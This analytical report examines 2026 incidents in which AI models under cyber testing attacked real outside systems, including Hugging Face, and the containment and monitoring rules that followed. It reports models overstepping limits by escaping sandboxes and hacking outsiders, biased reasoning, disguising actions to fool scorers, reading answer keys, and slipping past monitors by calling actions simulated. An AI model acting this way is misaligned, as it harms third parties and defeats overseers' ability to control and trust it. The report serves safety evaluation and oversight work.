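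Anthropic tried something close to this in a simulation. It placed its models in a simulated internet and gave them a capture-the-flag task that they could not solve within the rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are useful for comparing models but don't estimate rates for everyday use, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

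The cases are even weaker evidence about the versions that customers use. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in an ExploitGym test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that its current filters against hacking would have stopped its first three incidents near the beginning. But another Anthropic monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of them when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor to treat the actions as simulated too.

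### Faulty tests or faulty models

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test) than to a failure of alignment. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they had been told in their instructions that there was no internet. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped after identifying its target as real, and took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

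Anthropic then tested that explanation by replaying parts of the runs, and the results contradicted much of it. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also added signs that the target was real just before the point where the model committed to publishing the malicious package. This raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. Only a direct statement that the target was on the public internet reliably made it drop the original plan.

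A false belief is therefore not enough to explain what Mythos 5 did. It better explains what Opus 4.7 did, though the belief was different. Opus 4.7 openly wrote that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was allowed. In replays, evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which the model acted against the company from 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero.

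The newest model's encouraging result depended on luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the open connection. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues had seen the same biased reasoning in Mythos 5. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic admitted that it had inferred too much about its models' beliefs from what they said they believed. It also regretted omitting from Mythos 5's final training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. It had omitted them partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy.

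The later account is more credible because it rests on experiments and is less flattering to the company that makes the models. Irregular still holds that its incident shows nothing notable about how any particular model behaves. But the connection was open in a great many runs and the models attacked outsiders in very few, so the setup mistake can't be the whole cause. The models' faults don't fully explain it either, since Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened on a properly sealed network.

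AISI was more willing to blame itself. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. According to OpenAI's account of the same test, the instructions named some systems as off limits but did not explain what the agents could do on the internet. AISI thought its own choices were only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

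OpenAI blamed both missing safeguards and its models' behaviour. It already monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, though it is easier to design monitoring that catches an attack after it has happened. OpenAI also found that sophisticated cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, so training may have rewarded the behaviour that later caused the attack.

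In most of these cases the model was stuck. OpenAI's agents had tasks that no model had solved, two of Anthropic's models lost their targets, and Opus 4.7 turned to the real company only after more than 1,800 actions against the simulated one. Anthropic tested how much being stuck mattered by changing the research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty. In replays that started soon after its target disappeared, the model always gave up within four turns.

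Testers who want to measure a model's best performance give it a large budget and encourage it to persist, because a model that gives up early gets a low score. The same persistence led the agents to act outside the bounds of the test when the task had no solution. Giving them a way to stop would have been an easy precaution in these cases, but a model might also use it to abandon a task that it could have solved with more effort, and the test would then understate its ability.

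### Criticism of the disclosures

Three days after OpenAI first admitted responsibility, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack, saying the company was still investigating. The technical report came out on 26 August, five weeks after the first disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

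Forlini pointed out that OpenAI still had not published the instructions it gave the agents. This omission matters because the results of Anthropic's replays depended strongly on what the instructions prohibited. She also found the report much less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems. It is reasonable to withhold some details of the attack, since a full account could help someone repeat it, but this reason does not apply to the wording of the task.

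OpenAI let outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, spend a total of six days at its offices and gave them access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. The investigation focused on the week from 7 to 13 July and did not cover the warnings in May, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs. Outsiders have therefore checked the agents' actions much more thoroughly than the company's failure to notice them.

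The agents had also disguised what they were doing in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. All the examples the researchers saw were small and were meant to fool the scoring program, not human readers. Still, anyone who reconstructs such an incident from the agents' own logs has to consider that some entries may be false.

Meta disclosed much less than the others. Two days after Meta's announcement, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter asking about the company's sandboxing, its ability to detect unusual activity as it happens, and who authorises tests with weaker safeguards.

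AISI was unusually candid in its report, but it was generous to describe the episode as behaviour surfacing in "a controlled evaluation", because strangers received malicious files and nobody at the institute knew for three days.

The companies' accounts call for caution because the companies mostly investigated themselves and chose what to publish. METR has called for developers to log such incidents systematically and open the worst ones to independent investigation. Anthropic has since given METR an initial eight weeks to examine all four of its cases, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt meant to show off powerful products, according to Pinsent Masons. The evidence is against this in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI knew its own models were behind it. Anthropic's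 later findings also made its products look worse.

### What the accidents revealed about ability

Planned tests had already shown that models could find unknown flaws and take over simulated networks. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents did both against a working company, over several days and without a human directing them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached some milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the task because the results would help the others. Others recruited, assigned work or kept shared tools running.

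ExploitGym could not have measured any of this, since it scores each agent separately on one flaw at a time. An agent could help break into a real company and still get credit only for the answer it already had. A developer looking only at the scores would have underestimated what its models could do together. But the accident is a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal could achieve with the same model, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with far more computing power than its customers can buy, and the agents often got in one another's way.

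Anthropic's cases revealed less about skill, because the models mostly exploited weak passwords and other basic faults, which Irregular says most leading models can now do. Their willingness to do this was the surprise, and Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of it. None of those audits had included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs of whether the environment was real. Similarly, AISI's agents showed that a model might try to deceive a stranger without being told to, but not that it was good at deception, because the maintainer rejected the code.

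The accidents also provided mixed evidence about detection, which can't be studied on simulated networks that have no security team. Hugging Face discovered that it had an intruder before OpenAI knew, but the two companies that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. It is unclear in both cases how long a model that was trying to hide from people would have gone undetected.

Some of this behaviour can also make a model look more capable than it is. Kimi K3 read the answer key, so a correct answer from that run would not have been evidence of its hacking ability. OpenAI's scores raise a similar doubt. If its models failed on only 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, at least one model produced a correct answer on each of the other 700, or 78%, more than the 60–70% the benchmark's designers thought possible. Their estimate may have been too low, but some of the correct answers may have come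 from cheating, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

Anthropic later built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, with flaws that were easy to exploit so that it would measure willingness more than skill. None of its released models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs, which supports OpenAI's suspicion that habits learned in training contributed to the original attack. The test doesn't establish that the released models would behave safely under the conditions OpenAI's agents had. The simulation gave them a short path to Hugging Face, while OpenAI's agents had days, large budgets and hundreds of other agents urging them on.

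## How evaluators changed their testing, and what realism it costs

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped some of their cyber tests and wrote stricter rules for running them. The rules make tests less likely to harm outsiders. Some also take away things a real attacker would have, or end a run before the model has shown what it can do, so a dangerous model could look weaker than it is.

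### Which tests stopped, and when they resumed

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, a day before it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own models. It then blocked the benchmark entirely and did not automatically allow even lower-risk cyber tests to restart, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It brings models back into use one piece of work at a time and sets conditions on the environment, network access, instructions, monitoring and review.

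Anthropic paused outside organisations' cyber tests of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that both had resumed under new rules.

AISI ended all related tests on 28 July and disabled internal access to the most capable models. In late September it released its simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Its Zero Energy tests, published in December, ran without internet access.

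Irregular disabled the scenario with the unlucky company name. In August it promised a white paper on running cyber tests securely, including when a test should have internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part.

If a developer pauses testing but continues training, its models keep improving while nobody measures them. Both companies also paused some training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported OpenAI's pause on 18 August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it carried out smaller tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

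### The new rules and their costs

The organisations' rules overlap a great deal. In the table, "argued" means there is a reason to expect a loss of realism but no figure for it.

| Rule | Failure it answers | Possible cost to the result | Evidence for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | Models attacked outsiders over open connections | Removes tools and manuals that attackers use | Argued |
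| Isolation checked before each run | Nobody noticed that a "sealed" network was open | Leaves less time for testing | Argued |
| Tasks confirmed solvable | Models with no permitted way forward looked outside | Removes the hardest tasks | Argued |
| Scope written as an instruction | Models believed a false statement that they were offline | Could help, hinder or alert the model | Effect on conduct measured, effect on scores argued |
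| Monitoring that can stop a run | Attacks went unnoticed for days or months | Ends runs before the ability shows | Measured for ordinary filters, argued for new monitors |
| Conditions on outside testers | Developers did not watch contractors' tests closely | Fewer tests, or less independent ones | Argued |

### Internet access only with a reason

Under Anthropic's rules, cyber tests run by default in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

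AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access and is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges. It already had such controls in all its other tests, but had left them out of the ranges for the sake of realism.

OpenAI at first cut off all outgoing traffic from its research computing platform, and later removed the download service its models had broken through. That service had been a compromise between a sealed network and an open one. Other compromises may be more secure, but any service that fetches things from outside is software that can have flaws.

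Irregular and AISI both defended internet access, but neither gave a figure for how much a sealed network lowers scores. Testers can recover some of the lost realism by loading manuals and software into the sandbox beforehand, though they have to guess what the model will need.

Sealing the network can also make a score more accurate, because a model with internet access can easily cheat by looking up the answer. In July, before its own incident, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to weigh the loss of realism against the inflated scores that internet access can produce.

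A tester deciding whether to allow a connection can first test the model in a simulation. Anthropic has made three simulated scenarios a standard part of its checks before release. One gives the model ordinary programming work that it cannot finish without probing or breaking out of a pretend sandbox. Anthropic (2026) found that Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in 0%. A bad result is a stronger reason to refuse a connection than a good result is to grant one, because Anthropic is unsure how far behaviour in simulations carries over to the real internet.

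### Checks on the sandbox and the task

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the setup and then by trying to get out. Testers tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. A person supervises closely, the internet is off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

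This check is itself a dangerous-capability evaluation, since it asks a skilled model to escape. It is justified because accidents are too rare to find by waiting for them. If one ordinary run in 10,000 comes across a fault, there is about a 97% chance that 300 trial runs will all miss it (0.9999^300 ≈ 0.97). A model that is deliberately looking for the fault should find it much sooner, but may still need a long time. Irregular's incidents usually began hundreds of turns into a run, and Anthropic advises testers to carry out the check at length.

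Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach something outside. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. Setup mistakes have therefore been a more common problem at Anthropic than sandbox breakouts, and a routine check before each run is well suited to catching them.

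The check shouldn't change a model's score, but on a deadline as short as Irregular's, time spent on the sandbox leaves less time for drawing out what the model can do.

Testers must also confirm that the task has a solution. AISI has added checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that a model can solve them in the intended way, and Anthropic asks its partners for something similar. These checks also improve the measurement for most tests.

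The surest way to confirm that a task is solvable is to solve it, so a set of confirmed tasks may include few that are too hard for people and earlier models. If OpenAI dropped the 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had solved, it would remove the ones that filled the agents' message board, but also every task on which a new model could do something its predecessors could not. Nobody can confirm in advance that a piece of current software contains an undiscovered flaw, so requiring confirmation suits puzzles and ranges much better than searches of real code.

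For an open-ended search, a tester could instead give the model a way to report that it is stuck, as Anthropic did in its replays. But the model may sometimes give up too early.

### Telling the model where to stop

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, and none specified which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic now wants every set of instructions to name the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also wants limits phrased as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. If the instructions say "You do not have internet access" and that turns out to be false, the model may conclude that whatever it finds online is part of the exercise.

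Replays of Mythos 5's run give some evidence of how much a clear instruction helps. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had since taken one turn of its own, and 40% when it had taken three. Without the message it never stopped.

These figures are a reason for caution about long tests, where the opening instructions may be hundreds of turns back by the time a model gets stuck. But the replays began with a model that was already misbehaving, and an instruction given at the start might prevent the misbehavior. Repeating the instruction during the run seems sensible, although Anthropic did not test how well that works over a whole run.

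A list of permitted targets could raise or lower capability scores. It shows the model where to look, which a real intruder would have to find out, but a cautious model might avoid steps that the list allows. The replays measured whether the model stopped, not how well it hacked. OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made its models far less likely to attack infrastructure doesn't measure hacking skill either.

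A model can also tell from a list of permitted targets that it is in an exercise, but removing the list would not hide this. In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

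### Monitors that can end a run

AISI is introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. OpenAI is putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. Anthropic has built a monitor that looks for a model aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers have to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, using a monitor given the scope of the exercise.

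Irregular explained that real incidents are hard to spot in a hacking test because most existing monitors flag the attacks that the model is supposed to carry out.

Anthropic found evidence of this when it ran the filters from three of its released models over the transcripts of its first three incidents. Every filter triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because of the instructions alone. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each filter flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session. A cyber test with these filters on would measure almost nothing, so Anthropic does not use them in such tests.

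A more lenient monitor can have the opposite problem and block too little. Anthropic also tried its programming product's built-in monitor, which blocks dangerous actions during automated work. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the unreleased research model's. That model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and the monitor had instructions to allow such exercises.

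A monitor that watches the edge of the sandbox avoids much of this problem because it can ignore hacking directed at the permitted target. Anthropic reports that its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. To know how much they reduce a test's accuracy, a tester would also need to know how often they wrongly stop a run.

Even a very low rate of false alarms could cut many long runs short. Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions. If a monitor wrongly stopped one action in 1,000, and its errors were independent, only about 15% of runs that long would reach the end (0.999^1881 ≈ 0.15). At one error in 100,000, about 98% would. Long, persistent runs are the most likely to be stopped early, and a strong model may show its ability only near the end of such a run.

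How testers score a stopped run also affects the results. If they count it as a failure, the model looks weaker. If they leave it out, the remaining runs may be a biased sample, since the model may have behaved differently in them. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of stopped runs and have a person review each one, restarting it if the alarm was false.

Breaking out of a sandbox is also a dangerous ability, and a test that ends at the first attempt can't measure it. Measuring it requires a separate test with stronger containment. AISI published one, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026.

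### Conditions on outside testers

Before the incidents, Anthropic had put a lot of effort into monitoring its own agents. It admitted that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the rules described above. The rules do not apply to customers who use models with the normal filters. Anthropic says it singled out cyber tests because they reward a model for persistence and for working around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

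On 4 August OpenAI announced a review of its arrangements with outsiders. The review would cover how the company identifies risky tests, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lower safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring, when a test must stop, and how quickly testers must report an incident. Irregular plans to agree each test's setup with its customers in writing, and to recheck invented company names before every run, because somebody may have registered one since the last check.

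These conditions give a developer more control over the people who examine it. For example, Anthropic helps decide whether an outside tester may use the internet, and a refusal could lower the score of Anthropic's own model. There is no sign that the company has used the rule this way, and after four incidents it has good reason to be careful. A tester can protect itself by reporting which conditions it asked for and which it got.

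Governments have also begun to issue advice. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, is for organisations that test AI's hacking ability or want to use AI in their cyber defences. It concentrates on tests where a model can run code, use passwords or reach a network, or where some of its safeguards are off. It addresses senior managers first, because they authorise the tests and are accountable for the risk.

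The guidance warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. Anthropic's replays support that warning, because an instruction lost much of its effect within three turns. The guidance also advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, and to give it few permissions and short-lived passwords that they can quickly cancel. These precautions should reduce realism only slightly, because the simulated network can have as many passwords of its own as the scenario needs.

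Another recommendation is to rehearse an emergency shutdown. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disable 311 storage areas that the models had used for messages. Nine days later, the company found and shut down one more version from the same family of research models.

### Who can afford the new precautions

In spring 2026, before any of the incidents became public, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. A small non-profit or a university group can't reassign staff on that scale. It would have to build a hardened sandbox (perhaps inside a second one), pay for a monitor that reviews everything the model does, and keep someone on call to respond to alarms. The sandbox is mostly a one-time expense, but the cost of monitoring grows with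 every run.

Free tools can reduce the burden. AISI has released a toolkit for sandboxing agents and Transect, a program that helps people follow what an agent did. A third AISI tool, optstop, ends a set of runs once the estimate is precise enough. Stopping early saves money and, since each run carries some risk, should also make testing safer with little loss of accuracy.

An outside tester could also run its tests inside the developer's environment. Anthropic's rules apply in full to partners that use their own sandboxes, software or agents, so a tester that used Anthropic's would presumably have less to build. It would also be less independent, because the developer could see the questions and the tester might not notice a fault in the environment that kept scores low.

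So far there is evidence only of a temporary loss of access. Anthropic's pause seems to have lasted longer for outsiders than for its own staff, and both have since returned to work. Access was already limited before the summer. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own external testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked. AISI is a well-funded government body, so money alone does not secure access. Stricter containment rules give developers another reason, sometimes a sound one, to refuse access.

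The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, had tried to resolve this conflict two months before the incidents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written with support from Google, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It warned that developers were restricting access over security concerns, while outside testers lacked the information they needed to do their work well.

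Their framework is a table that matches six types of access with seven risks and gives each combination a rough severity rating. The access ranges from sending the model questions to seeing its internal workings, its training data or the computers it runs on. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen passwords, and access that continues after it should have ended. They then suggest technical, procedural or contractual precautions and assign them to the developer, the tester or both. A tester who only needs to ask the model questions would not have to meet the standards for one who handles the model itself.

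This proportionate approach is better than a single standard for everyone, which would either exclude small testers or protect too little. But the seven risks mostly concern what people might do to a model or with it. The harm in the incidents at Irregular and AISI came from running a model with its filters off and a connection open. Nobody stole or tampered with anything, and testers can run a model this way without seeing its internal workings. A revised framework would need to consider what the model can reach as well as what the tester can see.

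Hurel and colleagues also propose common terms and levels of access across the industry, shared security standards, and regular revision as threats change. Common standards could help small testers most, because an organisation that had proved its sandbox safe to one developer would not have to prove it again to the next. The framework covers only closed models and excludes tests by government regulators.

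## How much underestimation developers and governments accept

Safer testing can underestimate a model's capabilities by an unknown amount, and the developer still has to decide whether to train, use or release the model. The developer could set a numerical tolerance for error, as dam builders do when they design for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood. Companies have mostly adopted decision rules instead. They test weakly and leave a safety margin, test at full strength behind strong containment, add safeguards without proof that the model needs them, or wait.

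### What the published frameworks require

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets no limit on the chance that its tests miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, which leaves them and their reviewers to judge whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. For example, the company thinks its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that this belief may be wrong and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

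OpenAI specifies how much harm it wants to prevent (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but not what chance of missing it is acceptable. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound and plans to combine cheap tests it can run often with rarer "Deep Dives", but the framework gives no details of the capability tests. By treating results as lower bounds, OpenAI admits that scores can be too low, but it doesn't limit how low. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

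The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, collected the cyber thresholds of six member companies, and none includes a permitted error rate. Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". According to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), several companies describe the help that concerns them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and developers have to judge what these words mean. The forum also considers it an open question how much evidence a company needs to decide that a model has crossed a threshold. Two companies could therefore get the same score and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its own rules.

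The EU's Code of Practice addresses underestimation more directly. Signatories must match their elicitation to likely misusers, decide beforehand what level of risk they will accept, and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements in a model after testing, but signatories choose its size. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law, and said that its own framework remained the foundation.

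Requirements for keeping the tests themselves safe are less detailed. Anthropic's policy covers the theft and misuse of models in detail but has no rules for containing a test. The company wrote those rules separately, after its incidents. OpenAI has promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations.

### A weaker test with a safety buffer

A safety buffer is a margin between the test score that triggers action and the level thought to be dangerous. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can carry out a 20-hour attack by itself. The developer could first try the model on a two-hour attack in a sealed network, and begin full testing only if the model succeeds. A model that fails the short attack will presumably fail the long one, so the developer avoids running its riskiest tests on models that are far below the threshold. The easier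 test may also be more informative, because weak models all score zero on the hard one.

An argument from AI safety forums extends this to elicitation. A developer can use weak elicitation at first, as long as it is running the full tests well by the time a model reaches the danger threshold. It must therefore prepare those tests in advance or be willing to stop and wait for them. If it can't predict how scores on the easy test relate to scores on the full one, it must also start full testing at a lower easy-test score.

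It is difficult to decide how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The company planned to test again after every fourfold increase. A model just below the trigger could therefore grow fourfold before anyone tested it again, which left a factor of only 1.5 to cover every other error, including poor elicitation.

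In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer, along with a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. It decided instead to match the effort of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how much further progress would raise scores, because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) describes on its website where it fell short under the old policy. Its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of serious underestimation was low.

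Fast progress makes the buffer harder to size. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months (2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4). If attackers can also get models to complete tasks twice as long as testers can, a developer that tests every six months needs a nearly fivefold buffer. But if progress becomes twice as fast, the task length grows 5.9-fold between tests, and the buffer is too small even if testers elicit everything the models can do. Such a speed-up is plausible, since two models rose well above AISI's trend within months.

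A developer can respond by testing more often. If progress became twice as fast, halving the interval from six months to three would exactly make up for it. In 2024, Anthropic instead lengthened its interval from three months to six, because it had found that the quarterly schedule forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Running quick tests often and thorough ones occasionally, as OpenAI plans to do, is a sensible compromise, but it works only if the quick tests reliably give a warning.

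The buffer should also be larger when the developer might be unable to add restrictions after discovering a mistake, as with a model that people can download or that someone might steal. The rule suits abilities that are still clearly out of reach. It is much less useful in cyber, where the strongest models have already passed the level the buffer was supposed to keep them below.

### Full-strength tests behind strong containment

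A developer can run a test close to a real attack instead of guessing how a weaker test relates to one. To do this, the developer removes the model's refusals, gives the model good tools and a large budget, and relies on containment to prevent harm.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows what a developer can gain from further testing. In August 2026, OpenAI thought the model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, further evaluations convinced the company that it did. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company strengthened its safeguards for the release.

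The argument against this approach is that containment can fail when testers most need it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, the models ran with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". OpenAI followed the rule, but its containment was too weak for the models it was testing.

The usual response is to build better containment, and OpenAI has spent heavily on it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. If the same overhead applied to a test with a fixed budget, the tester could run about a sixth fewer attempts.

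Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI designed the monitoring to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. This would have been a big improvement in July, when the attack went on for days, but it may still be too slow for some accidents. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems ran it.

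AISI's Zero Energy tests, which ran on a sealed network with the models' safeguards off, are better evidence that the approach can work. But in biology, even a perfectly sealed room would not contain the knowledge that a successful test produced. Full-strength testing can therefore be a reasonable standard for cyber, at least for organisations that can pay for containment, but nobody should demand it for the whole process of making a biological weapon.

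### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model needed them. Since October 2024 its policy had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. Anthropic had been able to make that case for earlier models, but it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

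Its evidence included the small trial in which people with the model wrote much better attack plans. The trial didn't show that anyone could carry out the plans, but it raised serious doubt, which was sufficient under the policy.

OpenAI made a similar decision that summer. In June it warned that its models were approaching the "High" level in biology, and announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. In July, as a precaution, it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached that level, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

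The reasoning behind both decisions can be written as an inequality. If safeguards cost c and would prevent a loss of L from a dangerous model, they are worth adding whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is greater than c/L. If L is 1,000 times c, the threshold is 0.1%. A developer doesn't need a precise or realistic test to decide that the probability is higher than that, so it can avoid the most hazardous experiments, which is why the approach suits biology so well.

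In January 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of its misuse filters increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. On 14 May, about a week before it released Opus 4, the company also narrowed its security commitment by removing sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that people were more likely to misuse the model by getting round its safeguards than by stealing it.

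Filters can also block people who are trying to prevent harm. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the July attack with Anthropic's Claude models, but the filters blocked the requests because they included logs containing real attack commands. The team had to use GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware instead. Those filters were for cyber misuse, but biologists who study dangerous pathogens could face the same problem.

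Developers can't approve every future victim in advance, so exemptions for trusted users don't fully solve this, though developers can argue that they solve most of it. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for cyber defenders only after the emergency.

A larger objection is that the developer now depends on safeguards whose strength is also uncertain. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had blocked several accounts for activity that could support bioweapons development. This shows that the company catches some suspicious users, but not how many it misses or whether the blocked users could have succeeded.

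Adding safeguards also leaves the ability unmeasured. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 did not establish how far the model was above or below the threshold, so it left unknown how much damage people could do if they got past the filters. Developers cannot use this approach for downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards.

Anthropic has since taken a similar approach to another danger. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached the threshold for automating AI research in the company's policy, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold.

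A developer can act as if the danger were present only while it can provide the next level of protection. For models that could replace the rare specialists needed for novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further and would probably require security that can withstand well-resourced attackers. A company that can't yet provide the protection it has judged necessary has to accept more risk or wait.

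### Waiting until testing is safe

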